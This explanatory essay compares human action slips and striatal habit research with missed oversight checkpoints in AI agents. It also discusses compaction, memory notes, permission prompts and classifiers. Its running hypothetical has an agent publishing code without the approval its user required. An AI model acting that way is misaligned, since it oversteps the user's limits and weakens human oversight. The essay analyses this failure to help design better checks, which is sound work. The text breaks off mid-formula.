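# Practised routines and missed checks: what research on automatic action predicts about oversight of long-running AI agents

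## Automatic action and oversight checkpoints: the basic ideas

Automatic action is action that runs quickly and with little attention once it has started, usually after much practice. Psychologists have studied it largely through the errors that come with it. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, gives the example of his own drive home from the university. Suppose he means to stop at the fish store, which is on the same route except for one turn. He talks to a passenger, misses the turn, and arrives home without fish.

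Suppose a developer gives a long job to an AI agent, a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email client. She asks it to repair a program and, just this once, to ask her before it publishes the new version. In her project, the usual sequence is to edit, test and then publish. A hundred steps later, the agent follows that sequence and publishes without asking her.

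The two cases look alike from outside. In each, a familiar sequence and a rarer one share their early steps, and the familiar one goes ahead at the branch point, where they diverge. It is much less clear whether the two cases are the same failure. The driver still knew about the fish and would have said so if his passenger had asked. The agent may have lost the instruction entirely because the software around it had shortened its history. Or the instruction may have been there but had no effect, or a note from an earlier job may have given the agent standing permission to publish. Each of these causes needs a different fix.

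### What makes an action automatic

People use the word "automatic" to mean that an action is fast, takes little attention, can begin without an intention, and is hard to stop, but these properties need not occur together. Norman and Shallice (1980) separated several senses of the term in *Attention to Action*. Someone walking on flat ground chose to set out but does not attend to the walking. Someone who brushes an insect off an arm never decided to do it. A skilled player can be fully aware of hitting the ball while attending to the opponent. When something draws a person's attention against their will, the shift feels automatic, yet it can disrupt whatever else they are doing. It therefore fails the usual laboratory test, which requires that an automatic task not interfere with another one.

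*On Automaticity and Control*, a post on a philosophy of mind site, turns this into a definition that applies to each feature of a process separately. A process is controlled with respect to a feature if it has that feature because the person intended it to, and automatic with respect to every other feature. When someone reaches for a cup, the movement is controlled as a reach for that cup, but the exact path of the hand is usually automatic, because few people plan it.

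The most important property of automatic action for oversight is that it is hard to stop, and experimenters can measure how hard. Datta, Cusack and colleagues (2008), in *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity*, showed 25 volunteers a long stream of single digits and asked them to press a button for every digit except 3. The volunteers pressed on 41% of the 3s. The researchers also recorded brain activity on the ordinary trial just before each 3. One component of the response, the P300, was weaker before errors than before successes, although the digits and button presses on those earlier trials were of the same kind. So the lapse had begun before the 3 appeared. The task was dull and regular, and it produced these errors without years of practice.

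Skill, habit and slip are easy to confuse because the same practice contributes to all three. A skill is something a person can do well on purpose. The driver steers equally well whether or not he remembers the fish. A habit is an action that its usual cue triggers even when the person no longer wants the outcome. A slip is a single action that departs from the person's intention.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), the psychologist James Reason calls an error a slip or lapse when the action does not go as planned, and a mistake when the action goes as planned but misses its goal because the plan was wrong. In the developer's case, if the agent considered her instruction and wrongly concluded that it no longer applied, it made something like a mistake, and comparing its actions with its plan would not have revealed the error.

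Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intact routines that belong to some other activity. He calls them strong habit intrusions, and Norman calls them capture errors. Most are harmless, but in 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people.

### How a familiar routine wins

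Norman and Shallice's account of capture errors comes from their explanation of how people manage complicated activities with so little thought. The basic unit of their model is the schema, a stored procedure for a stretch of action. Schemas are nested, so selecting the one for driving a car readies the ones for steering, stopping and overtaking, and each of those readies smaller ones.

At any moment many schemas are ready, and each has an activation value. The value rises when a larger schema activates it, when the situation matches its trigger conditions, and when the action serves a longer-term motive. It falls when a strong competing schema needs the same limbs or mental resources. Because competing schemas inhibit one another, a small lead tends to grow. A schema takes control when its value passes its threshold. Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling, and it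 needs no deliberate decision.

A second mechanism, the supervisory attentional system, can monitor the activity as a whole and raise or lower activation values. Its capacity is limited, and it can only bias the competition. It never picks the winner directly, so a strong enough trigger can beat it. The Stroop task, in which people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, is the classic demonstration: the printed word intrudes however hard they attend to the ink. Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that need this deliberate control:

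- planning or making decisions
- trouble-shooting
- sequences that are new or poorly learned
- actions that the person judges dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or a temptation

On this account, the driver goes home because the schema for the home route is strong and its trigger conditions are met all the way. The schema for the detour is new and weak, and it has to be active enough at one junction to prompt the turn. If the driver's attention is elsewhere for those few seconds, nothing boosts the detour schema's activation.

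The timing matters because a schema, once selected, keeps control until it reaches its goal, is blocked or is actively switched off, even if its activation value drops in the meantime. Attention is therefore needed mostly when an action starts and when it stops, since stopping takes a new selection. Norman and Shallice cite experiments in which people responded to a signal more slowly at the start or end of a movement than in the middle.

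Leaving out one step of a familiar sequence is also harder than it sounds, because the person has to keep inhibiting that step and may take it during a short lapse. One of the two psychologists had decided against another bite of a rich dessert, and then ate it. An agent told to "ask before publishing" must similarly hold back a step that would normally come next. This kind of instruction is a side constraint, a standing instruction about how a task may be done.

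Norman and Shallice acknowledged that part of the evidence for their model was introspective. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, but such a collection includes only the slips that somebody noticed. Patients with brain injuries provide firmer evidence. Those with frontal lobe damage tend to keep sorting cards by an old rule after the examiner has told them it is wrong, as the model predicts if supervision fails and the strongest schema runs unopposed.

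The neat division between supervised and routine action is more doubtful. Niki, Kumada and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks*, describe a patient with right frontal damage who was asked to wrap a gift at a table that also held calligraphy tools. The patient wrote out a list of gifts before wrapping, which none of the healthy participants did. Niki and colleagues conclude that frontal control, including monitoring and checking, is involved in familiar tasks as well as new ones. Cooper (2002), in *Order and disorder in everyday action*, leaves open whether separate control systems exist at all, and researchers have since debated the question using computer models of everyday routines. Norman and Shallice tentatively linked contention scheduling to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Recordings from one of these structures,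 the striatum, now let researchers observe more directly what happens as a routine forms.

### Checks left out and checks at the wrong moment

Monitoring means comparing the action under way with the intended one to detect mismatches. Norman argued that it must be separate from whatever selects and carries out the action, since people often catch a slip they have already begun. He thought this kind of feedback was close to a logical necessity for complex behaviour, "animal or machine". He also noted that when somebody forgets both a step and the intention behind it, little remains to reveal the error.

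In Reason's model, a person checks on progress from time to time. Johnson's lecture slides on the model reduce the check to whether the actions are going according to plan and whether the plan will still bring about the intended outcome. Many slips are failures of these checks. In the more common kind of failure, the person doesn't check at all, because a worry or distraction has taken up their attention just as a choice point arrives. Reason expects slips especially when a new goal or a change in local conditions calls for a departure from an established routine.

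A check can also come at the wrong moment. Reason gives the example of a person who returns from an interruption to a largely automatic task and asks "where am I?" Someone making tea will leave out a step if she thinks she is further along than she is, or repeat one if she thinks she is less far along. A patient safety course, University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, lists these errors under "overattention", after Reason's 1990 classification. Reason adds that conscious attention to a habitual action can itself disrupt it, as when someone thinks about their feet while running downstairs. More checking therefore doesn't prevent errors by itself, and for people a check is most useful just before a branch point.

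A person can miss a check without having forgotten the instruction. Roca, García and colleagues (2018), in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, describe an earlier experiment that found "goal neglect". A plus or minus sign told people which side of a display to read from, and some of them ignored the sign during the task even though they could state the rule before and after it. The NASA researchers Freed and Remington, in *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments*, model habit capture in a related way: the person fails to retrieve a relevant fact from memory and relies on a default assumption instead. In both accounts the person still has the instruction in memory, which is not guaranteed for an agent.

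### How an agent works

An agent is a language model plus an ordinary program that runs it. The model produces text, including requests to use tools, known as tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle. The program sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and the history so far. The model replies with text, a tool call, or both. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends everything back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

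In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code and the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, and reports that they pass. The full record of an agent's steps, calls and results is called its trajectory. People investigating agent failures can therefore study a full record, which researchers of human slips rarely have, but it shows only what the model received and produced, not why one led to the other.

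OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, and that Codex resends the conversation history with each request. The model therefore receives an instruction again with every request for as long as it stays in that history, whereas a human intention might fade between steps.

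An instruction may not stay in the model's context for the whole job. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once, and a long job fills it. The program then replaces the older history with a summary, a step called compaction, so that the agent can continue. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. In Codex, the compacted history includes an encrypted item, so a user cannot simply read it to check whether a particular instruction survived.

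Memory notes are the usual remedy. Claude Code includes the contents of a project file, CLAUDE.md, in every request, and Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules there. The agent can also save its own notes to a file, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, load at the start of a session. Rules can also be lost when the agent delegates work. A helper agent that starts fresh receives the project file but none of the parent agent's conversation, so it learns of a rule the user stated only in conversation only if the parent passes it on.

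In the developer's case, the first question is whether the instruction "ask before publishing" was still in the context window when the agent published. If the instruction was missing, the case resembles Norman's awkward one, in which the intention is lost along with the step. If it was still there, goal neglect is the closer comparison, though a similar outcome is weak evidence of a similar mechanism. Some researchers go further and claim that language models have nothing like a supervisory system.

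### Who does the checking

A checkpoint is any point where an agent, a person or a program is meant to check before work continues. (Anthropic also uses the word in a different sense, for saved copies of files that let a user undo edits.) Coding agents have five main kinds of checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | When it comes | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Before the agent changes anything | A person reads the proposed plan |
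| Permission prompt | Before a single action | A person allows or refuses it |
| Automated classifier | Before a single action | A model assigned to review actions lets it through or blocks it |
| Self-check | During the work or near its end | The agent, for instance by running tests |
| Final report | After the work | A person reads the agent's own account |

The research on people applies most directly to checkpoints where a person decides, especially permission prompts, because they repeat. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and suggests that manual review can become habitual. The approval rate alone cannot establish this, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that users should approve.

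A self-check has a different weakness because the model that acted also does the comparing, usually from the same context. If compaction has removed the developer's instruction, the agent can test its repair thoroughly and find no mismatch, because it no longer has the instruction to compare the repair against.

The classifier, at least, is separate from the agent. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, it blocks anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It tests for danger, so it can miss a safe action that the user did not ask for. Fixed rules are cruder but more dependable. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that a rule denying an action blocks it in every mode, so such a rule does not depend on anyone's attention or on what the summary kept. The final report comes too late to prevent a mistake, but it can still lead to a repair if it is accurate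 and somebody reads it closely.

None of the researchers on habit and slips made predictions about AI agents, and Norman's remark about machines concerned feedback in general. Applying their findings to agents is therefore an inference that needs testing against trajectories. The rival explanations for missed checks predict different patterns. If agents lose monitoring during routine work as people do, missed checks should cluster at branch points after long familiar stretches, with the instruction still in the context window. If compaction is the cause, the misses should begin after a summary drops the instruction and stop when the program supplies it again. If an over-broad memory is the cause, the trajectory should contain a saved note whose wording covers the action the user wanted to be asked about.

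## Rats running a learned sequence

The striatum is the largest structure in the basal ganglia, where Norman and Shallice tentatively placed the competition between routines. It receives signals from nearly every region of the cortex, along with a dense supply of dopamine. Neurons release dopamine when an action turns out well, and it helps strengthen the connections just used. The striatum sends its output to other movement areas and, through a relay called the thalamus, back to the cortex.

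Researchers who work with rats distinguish an inner part of the striatum, called dorsomedial, from an outer part, called dorsolateral. The inner part takes its input mainly from prefrontal cortex, and most researchers link it to actions an animal performs to get a particular result. The outer part takes its input mainly from areas that handle touch and movement, and most researchers link it to habits and skills. The review *The Striatum* (2015) argues that learning in these circuits extends to cognitive skills as well as movement.

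### How the firing moved to the ends of the run

Ann Graybiel and her colleagues at MIT recorded from the striatum while rats learned to run a T-shaped maze, where a cue told them whether to turn left or right for a reward. Smith and Graybiel (2014) review the results in *Investigating habits*. In untrained rats, neurons in the outer striatum fired throughout the run. As the rats practised and got faster, the firing gathered at the start and end of the run, and fewer neurons fired in between. The firing spread out again when the experimenters removed the rewards, but the start-and-end pattern quickly returned at nearly full strength once they restored the rewards.

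Smith and Graybiel interpret this as a sign of chunking, in which the brain joins separate actions into a unit it can run as a whole. People do something similar with phone numbers, and find it hard to resume from the middle if they are interrupted.

Neural activity was lower in the middle of the run, though some specialised neurons kept firing there. When each arm of the maze held a different reward, the outer striatum was also active at the turn. Neurons in the inner striatum, by contrast, became more active around the choice while the rats were learning, then less active with further training.

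On some runs a rat stopped at the junction and looked down each arm before choosing. The start-and-end pattern was stronger on runs without this hesitation, and the hesitation was linked to firing at the start of the run, before the rat reached the junction. Whether a choice gets any attention may therefore depend partly on how the run began, which matters for anyone who wants to place a check at a branch point. The link is only a correlation, but it held early in training as well as late.

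### A different sequence for different rats

Every rat in the maze experiments set off, turned and stopped, so the neurons might have been responding to those movements rather than to the boundaries of a routine. Martiros, Burgess and Graybiel tested this by teaching rats different sequences of lever presses, and reported the results in *Inversely Active Striatal Projection Neurons and Interneurons Selectively Delimit Useful Behavioral Sequences* (2018). The doctoral thesis behind the paper, *Characterizing Corticostriatal Circuit Function During Performance of Habitual Action Sequences* (Martiros, 2016), describes the experiment in detail.

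Each rat had two levers, and three presses made up an attempt. Only one of the eight possible sequences earned that rat chocolate milk, and no cue showed which lever came next. A correct attempt produced a click and then the milk, while a wrong one produced a burst of noise. In the first ten days, the rats spent 2% of their active time in spells when most attempts were correct. By days 31 to 40, they spent 55%. Even well-trained rats had spells of pressing other sequences or hitting one lever repeatedly, so the experimenters could compare the same movements inside and outside the learned sequence, in the same rat on the same day.

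Martiros recorded from 2,501 neurons in the outer striatum that appeared to be projection neurons, which carry the striatum's output. On average, they fired 0.4 spikes per second at rest, 1.3 or 1.4 at the first and last presses of the learned sequence, and 0.8 at the middle press. About four in ten responded strongly at the start, the end or both. When the rats alternated between the levers in an unrewarded order, the same population fired at about the same rate for all three presses.

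As a second control, Martiros took the firing of the rats that had learned each sequence and subtracted the firing of rats that had learned a different sequence but happened to press the levers in the same order. In all six sequences that used both levers, training had raised firing at the first and last presses and lowered it at the middle one.

The motor cortex showed no such pattern. Many neurons there fired with a particular press wherever it came in the sequence. Martiros then used light to reduce the average firing of motor cortex neurons from 3.3 to 1.5 spikes per second, but the average firing of the striatal projection neurons did not change. The start-and-end signal also persisted when Martiros silenced the fibres running from motor cortex to striatum during the task, so it probably comes from somewhere else.

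Fast-spiking interneurons, local cells that inhibit their neighbours, had the opposite pattern, firing most in the middle of the sequence. In MIT's *Distinctive brain pattern helps habits form*, Martiros suggests that these cells may prevent the projection neurons from starting another routine until the current one is finished. That would fit Norman and Shallice's claim that a selected schema normally keeps control until it reaches its goal. But the experimenters recorded from the interneurons without switching them on or off, so this remains a hypothesis.

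When a rat got the first two presses right and the third wrong, the start signal looked normal but the peak at the last press was missing. When a rat made one wrong press before beginning its learned sequence, the start signal moved to the second press. The signal followed the rat's own routine rather than the experimenter's division into attempts.

### Packaging and monitoring

Graybiel told MIT that the result "more or less proves" that the pattern packages a behaviour worth keeping. The unrewarded sequences are good evidence for this, since the same presses without the learned order did not produce the signal, but they do not fully separate reward from repetition. Martiros also examined the wrong sequence each rat made most often and found no start-and-end signal, but the rats had probably practised that sequence less than the rewarded one.

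None of these recordings measures monitoring. The experimenters did not give the rats a signal to detect mid-sequence, or change the correct order halfway through to see how soon the rats noticed. Other parts of the brain could be monitoring closely while the outer striatum is quiet.

The striatum helps carry out a sequence as well as start it. *Complementary Contributions of Striatal Projection Pathways to Action Initiation and Execution* (2016) reports that inhibiting either of the striatum's two output pathways after a sequence had begun impaired the rest of it. In *The Contribution of Premotor Cortico-Striatal Projections*, silencing the lateral striatum impaired both starting a sequence and carrying it out.

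Other laboratories have not always found the same pattern. Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, trained rats to press one lever five times for a reward. Early in training, average firing in the outer striatum stayed high throughout the sequence, while the inner striatum became more active at the start and end. In rats with more than two months of training, activity in the two parts was similar. Vandaele and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which Sales-Carbonell and colleagues did not detect start-and-end activity around rewarded actions. The review *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors* reports that in mice pressing a lever four times, some neurons marked the start or end of the sequence and others stayed active throughout.

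A difference between the tasks could explain part of this. Vandaele and colleagues' lever slid out to begin each trial and withdrew after the fifth press, so the equipment marked the start and end of the sequence for the rat. Martiros's rats had to start on their own and keep track of where they were in the sequence. It seems safest to treat the start-and-end signal as a feature of certain kinds of practised sequence, not of automatic action in general.

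### Outcome devaluation

An animal that runs a learned sequence smoothly, as a single unit, may still be doing it for the reward. The standard test for this is outcome devaluation. After training, the experimenter makes the reward unattractive, either by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea or by letting the animal eat its fill. The animal then returns to the task, with the reward withheld so that it cannot learn anything new from the result. If it responds less, the value of the reward was guiding its behaviour. If it responds as much as before, researchers call the behaviour a habit.

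In an early experiment by Adams, which Smith and Graybiel describe, moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after its food reward was linked with nausea, but overtrained rats kept pressing. Damage to the outer striatum keeps behaviour sensitive to devaluation (a drop in the reward's value) even after long training, and damage to the inner striatum makes habits appear sooner. These effects are the main reason for calling the outer part a habit region. Martiros gave four more rats unlimited chocolate milk for two hours before a test, and after extensive training they too kept pressing.

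An animal can have a well-packaged routine before it becomes a habit, and can still give it up when the goal changes. In the maze, the start-and-end pattern formed at about the time the rats became accurate. Rats that stopped training at that point avoided a devalued reward immediately.

*Hierarchical Action Control* points out another weakness of the test, which is that it identifies a habit by the absence of an effect, and an effect can be absent for many reasons. The paper proposes defining a habit instead as a sequence in which each action triggers the next. Devaluation also doesn't measure attention, because a rat pressing for milk it no longer wants might still be attending closely to the levers. The same limit would apply to a test that made the result of an agent's saved routine useless and checked whether the agent still ran it.

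In forming a habit, the amount of practice may matter less than what follows a mistake. Turner, Svegborn and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, trained rats to poke their noses into five holes from left to right. Doubling the number of practice sessions did not produce a habit. The researchers then divided the rats into two groups of twelve. Rats in one group could correct a mistake and continue, while those in the other got a five-second time-out and had to start again from the first hole.

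The rats that corrected themselves still responded to devaluation after more than a thousand rewarded sequences, while those that had to restart no longer did so to a significant degree. Turner and colleagues reason that correcting an error mid-sequence requires a rat to monitor its own actions, which slows habit formation. The restarting rats also responded less overall, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Even so, the result suggests that a routine with occasional mid-sequence corrections may stay open to change for longer than one that must restart after any error.

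### Silencing cortex during the run

If a habit ran entirely by itself, disturbing the cortex partway through should not affect it. Smith and Graybiel tested this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off through an implanted fibre. They targeted the infralimbic cortex, a small prefrontal area. It has no direct connection to the outer striatum, but damaging either area makes habitual behaviour sensitive to outcomes again.

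Researchers overtrained rats on a maze with a different reward in each arm, then devalued one of the rewards. Control rats kept running to the devalued reward when cued to go there. In other rats, the researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex only during the runs. These rats cut their runs to the devalued reward by about half. The change came within a few trials, after only seconds of silencing, and lasted on later days without further silencing.

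With more training, the rats developed a new routine of running to the good reward even when the cue pointed the other way. Silencing the same area blocked the new routine and brought the old one back. The rats again ran to the devalued reward when the cue pointed to it, and drank it, although they still avoided it in their home cages. In a separate experiment, the researchers silenced the area every day during overtraining, and the rats never formed the habit.

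*Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* (Barker, Glen and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result in mice. When the researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex just as a mouse pressed a lever by habit, the mouse again became sensitive to a change in whether pressing earned a reward. These results support Graybiel's remark in MIT's *How the brain controls our habits* that "some piece of your cortex" remains devoted to control.

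This area may control habits without monitoring them. In *Using Optogenetics to Study Habits*, Smith and Graybiel (2013) suggest that the rapid effect of silencing it points to moment-to-moment monitoring of behaviour that looks almost automatic. But silencing it made rats more responsive to a changed outcome, whereas removing a mechanism that catches mismatches should have made them less responsive. The area's activity also varied with how habitual the rats were over a whole session, not with whether they hesitated on a particular run. Smith and Graybiel also suggest that it may contribute a general state that favours habits. In Norman and Shallice's terms, it looks more like a source of extra activation for the current routine than a supervisor checking it.

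The light stayed on for the whole run, so the experiment also could not show which part of the run mattered. Later work from Kyle Smith's laboratory at Dartmouth points to the start. According to TherapyToronto's *Study looks at how the brain forms habits*, the strength of activity in the outer striatum as a run began determined how habitual the run was, and the rats then carried on as if on autopilot.

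An older maze experiment by Carr and Watson, which Smith and Graybiel recount, is the clearest example of a signal missed mid-run. The experimenters trained rats thoroughly, then moved the food and the end wall closer. The rats ran straight past the food and into the wall.

### Whether people form such habits

Brain imaging suggests that frontal control also declines as people practise. In 2015, Bassett and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging to measure how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together as people learned short sequences of finger movements. With practice, sensory and motor regions came to work more independently, and control regions in the frontal and cingulate cortex disengaged from them. The degree of disengagement predicted how fast a person learned. Disengaged regions may still be active, however, and the experiment did not test whether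 people became worse at noticing errors.

Researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to produce overtrained habits in people. *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, by Oh and Collins, lists several attempts, including one by de Wit and colleagues in 2018, in which more practice did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. One possible conclusion is that the findings in rats do not carry over to people.

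People may acquire the habit but usually correct it before it affects their response. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by controlling how long people had to respond. They trained some participants for several days and others only briefly, then changed the correct responses. Those trained for several days reverted to the old response more often, mainly when they had to answer within 600 milliseconds. Other researchers found that after several days of training, people still gave the correct new response but took longer to respond.

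Oh and Collins looked for the same effect without forcing anyone to hurry. Participants learned which of six keys to press at each location in a maze, over either 200 or 600 trials. They then learned a second version in which two of the responses had swapped. In the final test the two versions alternated at random, and a colour shown only at the start of each trial told participants which one applied. They had to remember it through the next step, then had three seconds at the last one to press as many correct keys as they could. The researchers measured habit strength as

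HI = (S₂ − R₂/2) − (S₁ − R₁/2)

where S is the rate of slips to the other version's response, R is the rate of other errors, and the subscripts mark the much-practised version (1) and the newer one (2). Subtracting half of R removes the slips that random pressing would produce. A positive value means that people slipped towards the much-practised version more than away from it.

Between half a second and one second into the response period, the index was 0.17 higher in the overtrained (600-trial) group. In the last half-second, the difference was 0.016 and not statistically significant. The early difference came mostly from the overtrained group making fewer slips while using the familiar version. Their extra slips in the newer version, the kind that matter for a capture error, were not significant on their own. Oh and Collins excluded about half of their participants for inattention or for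 not following the task, leaving 73.

The reply to de Wit and colleagues is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is strongest when people have well under a second to act. A person reviewing an agent's command has much longer, though they may not use it.

### Stopping one step in the middle

*Effects of proactive control and reward incentives* (Dodds, Falcon-Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) comes closest to testing a check inside a practised sequence. Participants saw six blue squares appear one after another, always in the same order, and pressed a matching key for each. In one sequence out of nine, one square was red, and participants had to skip that press and then continue as usual.

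In the first experiment, with 40 people, the word "Stop" appeared as a warning before the sequence began in half of the blocks. It stayed on the screen but didn't indicate which step would be red. People pressed the usual key on 30.5% of the red squares without the warning and 8.6% with it. The warning also slowed their presses on the steps before the red square, from a typical 384 milliseconds to 450.

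In the second experiment, participants received the warning every time, and the researchers analysed data from 51 people. Dodds and colleagues had reasoned that if attention to the warning faded, errors should climb steadily through the sequence. If each press triggers the next, errors should jump at the second step, the first one with a press before it, and then level off. Errors were more common at the second step than at the first. After that there was no sign of a steady increase, and the data made a rise of more than about three percentage points by the sixth step unlikely. The results fit triggering better, though fading attention may have made a small contribution.

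At least some people who failed to stop had heeded the warning and prepared to stop, though less than when they succeeded. Typical presses slowed from 330 milliseconds in ordinary sequences to 401 before a failed stop and 462 before a successful one. Failures became more common over the session as people got faster at the sequence. However, the people who sped up most were not the ones whose failures increased most, so growing automaticity is only one possible explanation. In a third experiment, paying people five pence for each correct stop sequence cut failures from 8.3% to 4.2%.

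### The prediction for checkpoints

The work on rats and people suggests that a check inside a practised sequence will get less attention than one at its start or end. It also suggests that a stop signal inside the sequence will take effect only after at least one more familiar action.

The evidence is strongest for the start of the sequence. The first step was easier to stop than the second in Dodds and colleagues' task, and firing at the start of a rat's run was linked to whether the rat later paused at the junction. The evidence for the end is weaker, because the striatal end signal does not measure attention and Dodds and colleagues found no sign that the last step was easier to stop. They also counted failed stops without measuring how long stopping took, so the idea that signals act late is an inference from those failures and from examples such as the rats that ran past their food.

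The prediction applies to checks that rely on someone paying attention to the task. An alarm that interrupts by itself may work better, since people in the experiments that Norman and Shallice cite reacted to a signal fastest in mid-movement. If the prediction is right, a developer supervising an agent would do better to approve a plan before work starts than to approve a familiar command halfway through.

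Applying the prediction to the agent itself is more speculative, because an agent has no limb already in motion and a stop message can reach the model before its next tool call. If agents resemble people here, they should often make one or more of a familiar routine's usual calls after a stop message that arrives in the middle of the routine, but not after one that arrives at the start. Researchers can count those calls in a trajectory, after checking that the message was in the context window. If the agent stops equally quickly wherever the message arrives, it does not share this human weakness.

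## Making coffee while interrupted

Dodds and colleagues chose which step their volunteers had to skip. In everyday life nobody chooses a step to be skipped in advance, so psychologists first had to find out where slips happen.

### Diaries of everyday slips

Starting in the late 1970s, Reason asked volunteers to keep detailed diaries of their own slips. *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) reviews what he and later researchers found. Slips tend to happen at branch points when people are preoccupied, and the wrong action is usually a familiar routine carried out intact. In one of Reason's examples, a person on the way to get the car stopped on the back porch and put on boots and a gardening jacket.

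The main kinds of sequencing slip differ in where the misplaced sequence comes from. In a repetition, the person repeats a sequence they have already done, such as adding sugar to the coffee twice. In an omission, they skip ahead to a later part of the task. In an intrusion, they perform a sequence from another task, usually a related one. Another kind of slip is using the wrong object.

Intrusions include Norman's capture errors. In William James's classic example from 1890, absent-minded people go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another, and end up in bed. Most people go to bed more often than they dress for dinner, and Reason found that people tend to lapse from a rarer task into a more common one.

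Diaries have the same weakness as Norman's collection, because people can record only the slips they notice. *What are absent-minded errors?*, a student summary of Reason's work, recounts how his wife boiled water for tea, opened the teapot and spooned in coffee. She noticed only when she smelled the coffee.

Diaries also don't record how often people got the same thing right. People spend much of their time doing familiar things in familiar places, so many of their slips would happen there even if familiarity had no effect on the risk. To measure the risk at a branch point, researchers also have to count the times people passed it without a slip, which takes an experiment or a model that can repeat the same task hundreds of times.

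### A network that makes coffee

Botvinick and Plaut wanted a mechanism that would produce these errors. They built a recurrent neural network, a set of simple connected units whose activity at one step feeds into the next, and trained it to make instant coffee and tea in a simulated kitchen.

At each step, the input units describe the object in view and the object in hand. Each output unit stands for an action, such as pouring, stirring or looking at the spoon. The most active output unit determines the action, the program updates the kitchen, and the new scene becomes the next input. The first input describes a cup of hot water and an empty hand, and the correct action for coffee is to look at the coffee packet. Once the packet is in view, the next correct action is to pick it up. Making a cup of coffee takes 37 steps, and making a cup of tea takes 20.

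Between the input and the output are 50 hidden units. The activity of each one is a number between 0 and 1:

aⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ))

Here aᵢ is the activity of a unit that feeds into unit j, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. For a hidden unit, the sum includes the activity of the whole hidden layer at the previous step, which carries information about earlier actions to the current one.

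The network needs that information because the scene can be ambiguous. Once the cream is stirred in, the input is a cup of pale brown liquid and a spoon, whether or not the cup contains sugar. The next step is to add sugar if there is none, or to drink the coffee if there is, and only the hidden layer can distinguish the two situations.

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on correct sequences. At each step they compared its output with the correct next action, and a learning rule adjusted the connections to reduce the difference. The training set contained four versions of the coffee task, since either cream or sugar could come first and the sugar could come from a packet or a bowl. It also contained two versions of the tea task and 267 single-step examples of actions that were possible in a given scene. The network went through the set 20,000 times.

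The network received the instruction to make coffee or tea only at the first step, so its hidden layer had to carry the instruction for the rest of the task. The network made no errors in 300 test runs. In 100 of those runs it received no instruction, and it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

Whenever the network adds sugar from a packet, its hidden layer goes through nearly the same series of patterns, shifted slightly according to whether the drink is coffee or tea. No unit represents a schema for adding sugar. During the cream steps, a similar small shift records whether the network has already added sugar. Because the shifts are small, a modest disturbance can turn the pattern for one context into the pattern for another.

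### What noise does to the context

To imitate distraction, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the network's hidden layer after every step. With a little noise, the network usually completed each subtask correctly, and most errors came at the transitions between subtasks. The same kind of noise caused repetitions, omissions and capture errors. The network sometimes added sugar twice and sometimes skipped it, and its most common error when making tea was to add cream, which belonged only to the coffee task.

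With more noise, the subtasks broke up, and the network began to resemble people with action disorganisation syndrome, a disorder that can follow brain injury. About 1% of the network's actions fell outside any completed subtask when the variance of the noise was 0.1, and 58% did when it was 0.5. For one patient making instant coffee at breakfast about a month after his disorder began, the proportion was roughly half.

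At a variance of 0.2, omissions made up 77% of the network's errors, compared with 30 to 40% in several groups of patients. But in both the network and the patients, the share of omissions grew as errors became more frequent.

Botvinick and Plaut examined the runs in which the network added sugar twice. At each step of adding cream, they compared its hidden pattern with two patterns from an undisturbed network, one for when the sugar was already in and one for when it was still to come. The actual pattern drifted from the first towards the second, and on average it became closer to the wrong pattern several steps before the error. The actions in between were correct because the steps for adding cream are the same either way.

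The two reference patterns were furthest apart near the start and end of the cream subtask, where the next action depends on whether sugar has been added. In the middle they were closer together, so noise could more easily turn one into the other. When Botvinick and Plaut added noise at a single step in the middle of the subtask, many errors followed at the next transition, but the same amount of noise at the end caused none.

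### Ninety-five drives home and five detours

The network also reproduced the bias towards the more common task. Botvinick and Plaut retrained it on three mixtures of tea and coffee and measured how often it put cream in the tea under the same noise. The odds of this error were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common.

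A simplified calculation shows why practice has this effect. Take Norman's drive home, and suppose that the driver has gone straight home 95 times and by way of the fish store 5 times. Let x stand for his internal record of today's plan, with 1 meaning home and 0 meaning the fish store. Distraction adds a random error to x, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. At the junction, he takes whichever route is more likely to be right, given x and how often he has needed each route before. The dividing line between the two choices is then

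x* = ½ − σ² ln(95/5)

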